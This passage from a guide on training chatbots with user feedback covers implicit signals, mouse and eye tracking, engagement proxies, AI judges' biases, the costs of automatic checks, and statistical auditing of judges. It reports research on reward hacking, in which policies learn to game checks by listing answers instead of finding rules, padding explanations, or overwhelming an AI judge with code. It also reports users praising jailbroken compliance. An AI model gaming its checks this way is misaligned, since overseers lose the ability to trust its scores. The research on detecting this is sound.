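Hong and colleagues also used the trained model to grade new answers. On 4,900 requests where the original reply had drawn a negative reaction, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 57.1% satisfactorily. Newer models tended to do better, but the link with release date was only moderate. Models did much worse when they had to respond to a complaint. The best at this, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 12.8% of 500 cases. Models apologised in 46% of their replies and went straight to fixing the problem in under 4%.

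These grades contain errors too, because the grader accepts more than a quarter of bad replies, but they are consistent with how users behaved. In a separate sample of 2,000 complaints, over 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor attempt to fix the problem. The shop therefore can't rely on users to complain again when the first attempt fails.

### Learning from the next message

A user's follow-up message can show that a response had a problem and explain what it was. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* counts five kinds of follow-up as feedback: praise, rephrasing, asking for clarification, pointing out a mistake, and pointing out a mistake with a correction. The researchers read every user message in 34 conversations from WildChat and 74 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users mostly come to test models. In the WildChat conversations, feedback appeared in 30 of 34 second messages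 and in 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

The definition is very broad, which helps explain why these rates are so much higher than the 4% to 13% of conversations found elsewhere. For example, asking for a label on a graph's axis counts as negative feedback, although the user may have thought of it only after seeing the graph. *UPSHIFT* (2026) notes that a follow-up may move the task forward instead of revising the last answer, and that people's goals change as they go.

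Short replies can be ambiguous. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives rules for interpreting "OK" in conversations about code. The reply counts as positive if the user goes on to use the result. It is neutral if it stands alone or if a request for changes follows, in which case the judgement is taken from the request. A change of requirements doesn't count as criticism of the answer unless the message also implies dissatisfaction, as in "Too complicated, use something simpler".

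Automatic detection makes further mistakes. In the dialogue study, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain any. Newer models can probably do better, but even people don't fully agree about these messages (kappa 0.70). *Reading Between the Lines* reports a positive or negative tone in about 8% of programmers' messages at Google, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. The detector at first mislabelled pasted error logs as anger, so the researchers had a model separate the logs from the programmer's own words. Its labels then matched human judgement in 75% of a sample of 150 messages.

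Praise is also a flawed signal, because a developer who rewards every praised answer could train a model to be more obliging about harmful requests. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the LMSYS conversations, these requests were also vaguer and less demanding, and the researchers found many attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, with users praising it when it complied. In WildChat, where people mostly brought their own tasks, praise followed better-written requests.

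The researchers avoided this by training only on complaints. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had objected, and used GPT-4o-mini to write a better answer, either after seeing the objection or from the original request alone. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also answered 20,000 randomly chosen requests. They then trained two small models on each set and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer, more detailed requests from WildBench. The table shows the results with data from WildChat.

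| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew a complaint, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew a complaint, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the detailed ones. The researchers suggest that it taught the models to guess at unstated wishes, which is useful when a request is vague but harmful when it already says exactly what the user wants. Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model's answers, which needed no feedback. A simpler method that only encouraged praised answers and discouraged criticised ones left Vicuna slightly worse on WildBench than before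 training.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, 2026) argue that user complaints are valuable. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But when only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller, so poor grading could hide the benefit of using complaints.

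Their evidence is stronger for mistakes they planted than for real complaints. Human and automatic checks of whether a revision had worked agreed well on planted mistakes (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). The researchers also only revised answers, without training a model, so they haven't shown that bad grading caused the low WildBench scores.

They also found that more detailed feedback helped the smaller model fix more of the planted mistakes. It fixed 49% unaided, 60% when told only that something was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. A thumbs-down with no explanation is closer to the second case. Only 48% of real complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question, according to an automatic check that people mostly agreed with. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the developer shouldn't train the model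 to make every pasta recipe vegan.

### Mouse and eye movements

Even when users send no further message, whether and how they read an answer may provide feedback. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tested whether reading behaviour shows which of two answers a person prefers. They recruited paid online workers, who chose a topic, asked a chatbot at least three questions about it and rated the answers. About every tenth of a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where on the text they were looking.

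The researchers removed 24 of the 83 participants after checking how much they had read and how well they summarised the conversation. The remaining 59 asked 1,336 questions and saw two answers side by side for 695 of them. On average, people spent longer on the answer they preferred and read further into it, but individuals varied a great deal. Some read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read the answer.

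The researchers trained a classifier to predict the preferred answer, a task where guessing would be right half the time. A model that saw only the text was right 55% of the time. Adding mouse and eye movements raised this to 64%, and leaving out the eye movements gave 63%. The true gain is probably a little smaller, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the cases they later tested on. Without this selection, the accuracy was 61%.

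They then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models and had GPT-4.1 mini compare the models' answers from before and after training, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Source of the preferences | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.12 |
| Text and mouse | 0.35 |
| Text and eyes | 0.11 |
| Text, mouse and eyes | 0.19 |
| The workers' own stated choices | 0.11 |

The last row does not show that watching people works better than asking them. The classifier learned from those same stated choices, so the researchers still had to collect them. The training methods also differed. The predictions, unlike the workers' choices, came with a level of confidence, which let the training give more weight to the clearer cases.

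Mouse movements were useful partly because of the website's design. Long answers overflowed their boxes, so people had to move the mouse into a box to scroll. When answers were short, the mouse was a much poorer guide to where people were looking. The shop would have to repeat the experiment on its own site, where many customers may be using phones, without a mouse to track.

There is also a limit to how much human effort the method can save. The classifier needs a record of someone reading each answer, so every new round of training requires new readers. It makes ordinary use more informative, but it can't replace an ordinary reward model, which can score answers that nobody has seen.

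### When behaviour is a poor guide to satisfaction

Long conversations can have opposite causes. At Google, conversations with a negative tone lasted about 10 turns and positive ones about 6, so length was a sign of trouble. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that a message expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. A developer who treats long conversations as a success would count both struggling programmers and infatuated users as satisfied.

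An action is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction the more common it is among dissatisfied customers relative to satisfied ones. Suppose 80% of the shop's 10,000 replies satisfy the customer, as before. If 30% of dissatisfied customers rephrase their question, and 5% of satisfied ones do so to add a detail, then 600 dissatisfied customers and 400 satisfied ones rephrase. A customer who rephrases therefore has a 60% chance of being dissatisfied, compared with 20% for customers overall.

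Leaving without another word could instead be a sign that the reply was good. If 60% of dissatisfied customers and 90% of satisfied ones leave this way, 1,200 of the 8,400 silent departures follow a bad reply. That is 14%, which is lower than the share of bad replies overall. If the shop treated every silent departure as a failure, it would be wrong about six times out of seven.

The shop can learn its real rates only by asking some customers, preferably a random sample, and comparing their answers with what they did. It has to repeat the comparison when the product changes. For example, if the assistant starts ending each reply with a question, more of the satisfied customers will write again.

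Social media companies have the longest experience of using people's behaviour as a substitute measure of their satisfaction. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter, whose ranking system predicted actions such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets the system would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw both sets mixed together and said, for every tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

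In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. Yet users in the study rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier. A company that looked only at time spent would have thought its users liked the ranking much more than they said they did.

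One explanation is that people click and linger out of habit or impulse, and would choose differently if they stopped to think. But stated preferences are an imperfect guide too. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared, while hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

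The comparison is limited because it covers about twenty tweets per person at a single time, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Chatbot users also ask for something specific, so it is easier to tell whether they got what they wanted than it is with people scrolling through a feed. The risk is greatest for a chatbot that people use for company or entertainment. It is lower in the shop, where customers rarely enjoy a long conversation about a refund.

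*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), in which young Americans designed news feeds, also concludes that stated preferences could complement engagement. Its participants' comments suggest that platforms keep using engagement because it suits their business, not because it reflects what users value. A developer who earns more when people chat for longer has the same incentive to rely on engagement.

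### Less interruption, more observation

Implicit feedback needs no pop-up, but it requires recording what people do, often without their noticing. Researchers have obtained these records on different terms. Tencent took the conversations for UXBench from users who had joined a voluntary programme, and removed identifying details. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting the researchers publish their conversations. The logs of Google's programmers came from a system that records use automatically.

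A voluntary programme is the fairest of these arrangements, but it brings back some of the bias that implicit feedback was supposed to avoid. People who let a company study their conversations may be more trusting or enthusiastic than those who refuse, and they may avoid private subjects once they know someone might read what they write.

Most chatbot users have made no such deliberate choice. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 policies and related documents from six chatbot developers and found that all six used people's chats for training. Amazon's written privacy policies did not mention this, but a notice in its Nova chatbot said the company might use conversations to improve its AI models. Some developers may remove sensitive details before training, but not all said whether they did. This matters because people tell chatbots personal things and often explain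 the circumstances, which they have less reason to do in a search box.

Timing and gaze can reveal things a person didn't choose to share. The mouse and eye study recorded positions ten times a second, so its minimum session of 90 seconds yields about 900 positions. These show where someone stopped reading and what they went back to, and they predict which answer the person preferred somewhat better than chance. Slow or repeated reading might also be a sign of poor eyesight or trouble with the language. The workers had agreed to the recording, and the researchers kept no video. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or even eye movements without consent.

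A few points of accuracy would not justify a webcam for the shop. It can learn more from facts it already has, such as whether the refund arrived and whether the customer had to write again. To detect skimming, it needs only the length of the reply and the time until the next message. It can then store a yes or no for skimming and delete the timing.

The shop should also say next to the chat what it records and why, and let customers refuse without losing the service. A line in a privacy policy isn't enough. In the eBay tests, few people guessed that pressing thumbs-down might send personal details, and customers are probably even less likely to guess that data is being sent when they haven't pressed a feedback button.

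## AI judges and automatic checks, with people auditing them

Software can judge an output as soon as the model produces it, whereas a developer who relies on users' behaviour has to wait until someone uses the product. The software can be an AI judge, which applies principles that people have written down, or an automatic check, which is a program that runs a test, compares an answer with a known one or looks up a record. The shop could use an AI judge to assess whether a reply about a refund is clear, and an automatic check to confirm that the refund appears in the payment records.

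AI judges and automatic checks can assess far more replies than the shop's staff could read. People still have to decide what counts as a good reply and find where the software misjudges them.

### Writing the standard down

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was the first well-documented large-scale use of AI judges. As Lambert describes it, people write a list of principles, for example that an answer should be truthful and not encourage violence. A language model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and the developer trains on the final versions. A model then picks the answer in each pair that better follows the principles, and the developer trains on its choices as if people had made them. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

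Since late 2024, developers have also increasingly used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for five mysterious ancient artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric has firm rules, such as requiring exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture, and looser ones about clarity and style. A language model can write a rubric for each prompt, often starting from a general one for the subject.

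The shop's rubric might give a reply 5 points for stating the right amount, 3 for saying when the money will arrive and 2 for a polite tone. A polite reply with the right amount but no date gets 7 out of 10. Whoever chose these weights has decided that the amount matters as much as the date and the tone together. People still judge what matters, but they do it once instead of for every reply.

A detailed rubric can produce consistent verdicts that few users would agree with. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how researchers wanted raters to agree on how violent television programmes were. Raters using the researchers' scheme agreed closely, but it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. An AI judge can apply a bad definition even more consistently. The shop should test its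 rubric on replies that customers have already judged before applying it to thousands more.

### What an AI judgement costs

AI judges were already much cheaper than people in 2023. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a person. The GPT-4 price covered judging the pair twice, once in each order, with a short explanation each time. The human price came from Google Cloud's rates for labelling text and left out the cost of training raters.

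The price gap has since widened. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, compared with less than one cent for AI feedback. Having one person judge each of the 50,000 comparisons in the earlier example would cost $125,000 at $2.50 per comparison, while using an AI judge would cost $500 at one cent per comparison.

Human labels can be cheaper than this for simple work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a large project to train reward models, reports that each human comparison cost $0.10 to $0.70, so a one-cent AI judgement would save only 90% to 99%. The AI price also leaves out the cost of people's time writing the rubric and checking the judge, which can easily exceed $500.

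### Consistent but biased

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". Buying more labels averages out noise but not bias, as it does with tired raters' mistakes.

Suppose half of customers prefer replies with bullet points and half prefer plain prose. If raters choose the wrong answer at random 30% of the time, their choices will still split close to 50–50 over thousands of comparisons. But if an AI judge picks the bullet points 85% of the time, even a million comparisons won't correct its bias. A reward model trained on its choices will score bullet points highly, and the policy will learn to use them everywhere.

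*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured this kind of bias in five AI judges. The judges compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code that produces headings and bullet points. The bias score is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose plain prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means that markdown always won. A similar test compared short answers with padded versions.

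| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. This small sample gives only a rough idea of human taste, but the gap is large. The order of the answers made almost no difference (0.04 at most), although earlier studies had found it to be a serious source of bias. Newer AI judges may have different biases, so a developer should run this test on its own judge. The test needs only a few dozen rewritten answers.

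In Soumik's tests, judges did better when they scored each answer against a rubric, explained their reasoning and repeated the comparison in the opposite order, with a tie if the two verdicts differed. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched human verdicts on 71% of 400 comparisons for about $0.001 each. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 69.5% at about 15 times the price, so a more expensive judge isn't always better. Reversing the order doesn't correct a bias toward markdown, because the judge will prefer the same answer in either position. If the shop doesn't want to measure formatting, it could remove it before judging.

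Using several AI judges doesn't correct a bias they share, because averaging their ratings only reduces random error. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared AI judges' and people's ratings of how verbose models' answers were. The AI judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the answers' raw length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People were apparently more willing to accept that an answer might need to be long.

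A judge may also favour its own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small model, Gemma-4B, overestimated its own score on a medical test by nearly 11 points, even when marking against a rubric. Llama models showed no strong self-preference. The bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. A criterion such as "states the refund amount" is therefore better than "is helpful".

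### What automatic checks cost

An automatic check can run a program's tests or compare a calculation with the right answer, without judging style. People have to create the task and write the check, but each extra use then costs only computing.

Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered information in early 2026 from 18 people at AI laboratories and the companies that supply them with training tasks. A task with its check typically costs $200 to $2,000. A $1,000 task costs about $8 per graded attempt if a model attempts it 128 times, and about 8 cents per attempt over 12,800 attempts.

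A cheap but poor task can waste more money than it saves, because training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, according to an estimate cited in the same article. Several people quoted in the article found it harder to manage the experts who write tasks, and to check their work, than to recruit them. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because the usual training methods work by comparing better and worse attempts. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing.

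Many things people care about are hard to check automatically. Code can pass its tests and still be badly designed, and a payment record can confirm a refund without showing whether the customer understood the reply. An automatic check may also reject a correct answer because it is in an unexpected format. Accepting a bad answer is usually more dangerous in training, because the policy can learn to produce more like it.

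### How a policy exploits a check

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) showed models descriptions of toy trains, some travelling east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the difference, such as "trains with a red car go east". Their looser check tested only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train, so a model could pass by listing the directions (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on) instead of finding a rule.

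The stricter check renamed the trains and tested the same answer again. A real rule still works after this change, but a list of names doesn't. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, one with each check. For about 250 training steps, the copy trained on the looser check improved on both checks. After that, its score on the looser check kept rising while its score on the stricter one levelled off. By step 500, the gap between the two scores was about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained on the stricter check.

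The researchers also found such lists in the answers of some released models. Out of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini gave none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle setting and more than 80 at the highest. More reasoning also helped it solve more tasks properly. The evidence comes from one kind of puzzle, and the training experiment used a small model, but it is encouraging that one change to a check removed the shortcut without new human labels.

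Finding the weakness in advance is harder. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied this in a setting where a program could calculate the true quality of every answer. Small models had to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an action. One flawed check rewarded explanations for including enough relevant facts but didn't penalise them for including irrelevant ones. During training, the score on this check reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one example from late in training, the model cited eight facts when only three mattered.

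Another check tested only whether the explanation gave the right decision. Nearly every answer passed from the start, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. An AI judge, by contrast, did no harm in this experiment.

The researchers tested each check before training and could predict which kind of failure would occur, but could not reliably predict how much damage a flawed check would do. They wrote explanations of known quality, including padded ones, and measured how often the check preferred the worse of two. The check that ignored irrelevant facts preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time, and the one that looked only at the decision did no better than chance. They also recorded whether a check tended to score answers too generously.

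The shop can do the same with a few dozen replies. If its check only looks for the correct refund amount somewhere in the text, a reply that lists ten amounts will pass as long as one of them is correct. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching automatically for such false passes before training, and comparing the results of a stricter and a more lenient version of the check.

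Testing an AI judge in advance won't find every flaw. *Gaia2* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to overwhelm the checking system's AI judge with complicated code. Adding another check fixed the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that somebody has to look at the accepted answers themselves, because the training record shows which answers passed but not which of them should have failed.

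### Sending the hard cases to people

If an AI judge gets most of the easy cases right, a developer can save human labels for the rest. The difficulty is finding the hard cases without first asking people about all of them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose using a reward model to find them:

1. An AI judge, here GPT-4o, picks the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model learns from these choices and then scores both answers in each pair.
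3. The program subtracts the score of the answer the judge rejected from the score of the one it chose, and ranks the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the choice fits the general pattern. A gap near zero or below means that it may be wrong.
4. The program looks for two sharp bends in the ranked curve. Choices before the first bend are mostly right, and those after the second are much less reliable.
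5. At the far end, where the reward model strongly disagrees with the judge, the program reverses the choice without asking anyone. People start labelling at the edge of this group.
6. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI choices that seem safe. It leaves out some of the doubtful ones. The program then returns to step 3.

The researchers ran these rounds on a quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4% of that quarter in each round. The final reward model then labelled the whole dataset. In total, people labelled 6% of the pairs in a collection of chatbot conversations and 7% in a collection of summaries. On test pairs, the reward model was 89.6% accurate for conversations, compared with GPT-4o's 74.7%, and 88.0% accurate for summaries, compared with GPT-4o's 78.8%.

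They then trained a small language model on each set of labels. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat those of the same model without preference training, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Source of the labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
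| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the pairs well clearly mattered, because the same number of human labels on random pairs added much less. But the result that 6–7% of the labels can beat full human labelling may not hold in practice, because the researchers took the labels for the hard pairs from existing datasets instead of collecting new ones. They had first used a reward model trained on all the human labels to reverse 25% of the labels for conversations and 20% for summaries. They considered many of the originals mistaken, and reversing them did improve the trained model. However, a developer who has paid for only 6% of the labels can't clean them this way, and new labels on the hardest pairs would probably contain more errors. The researchers also used an AI judge to decide which final model was better.

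For the 50,000 comparisons in the earlier example, labelling 6% by hand would cost $7,500, plus $500 for the AI judge. If hard pairs took people twice as long, the total would be $15,500, about an eighth of the cost of having a person label every pair. A developer could test this method on a few thousand pairs that people have already labelled before relying on it.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* divided the work between people and AI on a much larger scale. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and possibly far fewer, since the paper reports 2,000 to 3,000 human annotations a week for about nine months, or about 100,000 in total. An automatic process selected and labelled tens of millions more pairs. Adding 12 million pairs without this selection barely improved the reward model, while adding selected pairs improved it steadily.

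Lambert describes other work with similar findings, where the best approach was to send a set of challenging items to people and most of the rest to AI. But he knows of no study of the right balance across a broad range of tasks, so a developer can't rely on another project's percentage.

### Auditing a judge with 500 human labels

Human labels on hard cases help fix the judge's mistakes, but they make the judge look worse than it is. To measure its overall accuracy, people have to label outputs chosen at random.

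Suppose the shop's judge passes 80% of 100,000 replies. The shop picks 500 at random and has people judge them too. People pass 72% of these 500. The judge passes 10% of the sample that people fail, and people pass 2% that the judge fails, so the judge's pass rate is 8 percentage points too high. The corrected pass rate for all 100,000 replies is 80% − 8%, or 72%.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. With a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, the general formula is

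corrected average = judge's average on the outputs that only it has seen − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the audited outputs

The judge helps correct for chance differences between the 500 replies that people labeled and the rest. In the example, the human labels alone also give 72%. But suppose the 500 replies happened to be slightly better than the rest, and the judge passed 82% of them and people 74%. The human labels alone would then give an estimate of 74%. Comparing the judge's 82% on the sample with its 80% overall reveals that the sample was unusually good, and the corrected estimate is still 72%.

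The judge therefore makes the estimate more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for its variance, which in simpler notation is

variance = p × (1 − p) / n + (d − b²) / m

Here p is the judge's pass rate, n is the number of outputs that only the judge has seen, and m is the number that people have audited. On the audited outputs, d is the share on which the judge and the people disagree, and b is the judge's pass rate minus the people's. In the example, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 99,500 + (0.12 − 0.08²) / 500, or about 0.00023. The standard error is the square root of that, 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points from the human labels alone. To reach 1.5 points without the judge, the shop would need about 880 human labels instead of 500.

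The extra 380 labels would have cost $950 at $2.50 each, which is less than the $1,000 it costs to have the AI judge all 100,000 replies at one cent each. If the shop wants only the overall pass rate, it should have the AI judge a random 10,000 replies, including the 500 audited ones. This costs $100, and the estimate is still about as precise as one from 830 human labels. Judging every reply makes sense if the shop also wants to find and fix the bad ones.

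A weak judge can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone would. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of comparisons between models' answers. If two models are evenly matched and the judge favours neither, 500 human labels alone give a standard error of 2.2 points. Using those labels to correct the judge's estimate gives a standard error of 2.5 points.

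A tuned version of the method avoids this by giving the judge less weight:

tuned estimate = human average on the audited outputs + λ × (judge's average on the other outputs − judge's average on the audited outputs)

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match people's. In the shop's example it is about 0.77, which makes the 500 human labels worth about 950. For the weak judge it is about 0.37, which makes the same number of labels worth about 580. Chen and colleagues show that with large samples of pass-or-fail verdicts, no other standard method does better than the tuned version. The previous section's correction for false alarms and missed faults would give the shop a standard error of 2.1 points from the same 500 labels, slightly larger than if it ignored the judge.

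All of this depends on choosing the audited outputs at random. If people checked only replies the judge had passed, they would reject 12.5% of them and miss the ones it had wrongly failed, so the formula would give 67.5% instead of 72%. The shop can check passes and fails at different rates if it picks randomly within each group and weights the results by group size. In the example, people accept 87.5% of the judge's passes and 10% of its fails, so the estimate is 0.8 × 87.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 72%.

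The method also treats the human verdicts as correct. If tired raters pass too many replies, the corrected figure will be too high. The shop should therefore have its most careful raters produce the 500 audit labels.

### Is AI feedback good enough?

Quality as well as price supports using AI feedback for most work. Lee and colleagues trained some models on human preferences and others on AI preferences, then had people compare the results. For summaries, people preferred the model trained on human feedback to the starting model 73% of the time, and the model trained on AI feedback 71% of the time. For helpful conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%. When people compared the two trained models directly, neither had a significant lead. On a test of harmlessness, 88% of answers from the model trained on AI feedback were harmless, compared with 76% from the model trained on human feedback.

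The reward models trained on AI labels were 2 to 8 percentage points worse at predicting human preferences than those trained on human labels, yet the final models were about as good. Occasional disagreement between an AI judge and people is therefore not enough reason to reject AI feedback. But these were fairly simple tasks for 2023 models, and the result may not hold for a product with millions of users and unusual requests.

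Lambert recommends that beginners try AI feedback first, and expects larger operations to add human data eventually. He reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive "moat". Their spending supports this, though it doesn't prove the data is worth the price. The laboratories publish little about what they gain from it, and Lambert says nobody has studied whether human data gives finer control over a model's behaviour in real products.

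Kraus and Kroll give a better reason to keep asking people. When users have to agree with a decision, such as whether a comment is toxic or what the main points of a meeting were, there may be no correct answer apart from what those users think. Some disagreement comes from carelessness or unclear instructions, and developers should reduce it. The rest reflects real differences between people, which a single AI verdict hides.

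An automatic check can confirm that $40 appears in a payment record, but the shop needs customers to tell it whether an apology sounds sincere. For most replies, an AI judge with random human audits is good enough, as long as the shop doesn't treat the judge's rubric as a substitute for finding out what customers want.

### When to audit again

An audit measures the judge's mistakes on one set of outputs. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots' behaviour, notes that training a policy against a checker changes the outputs it has to check, so its original accuracy figures no longer apply. The same is true of chatbots. Suppose the shop trains its assistant on the judge's verdicts and the judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 90%. Subtracting the 8-point error found in the earlier audit gives an estimate of 82%. But if the assistant has learned to exploit the judge, people might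 pass only 70% of the new replies, fewer than before the training.

The shop should therefore audit again after each round of training on the judge's verdicts, before it releases the new version, and also whenever it changes the judge's model, instructions or rubric. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, so it is worth running the judge on the same few hundred old replies every week, since a change in the verdicts shows that the judge has changed. The shop should also audit again when it has a new product or a different group of customers, even if the software is the same.

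Between full audits, the shop could have people label 100 random replies a month for $250. This would measure the judge's average excess to within about 7 points, so it would probably reveal a jump from 8 points to 20 but could easily miss a rise to 11.

*No Free Checker* also suggests scoring outputs with a panel of judges that the assistant never encountered in training. If the assistant's score rises with its own judge but not with the panel, it has probably learned to exploit that judge's biases. The shop can run this test cheaply after every update. Even if the panel's scores are good, the shop still needs the human audit, because the panel may also score answers higher for using bullet points.
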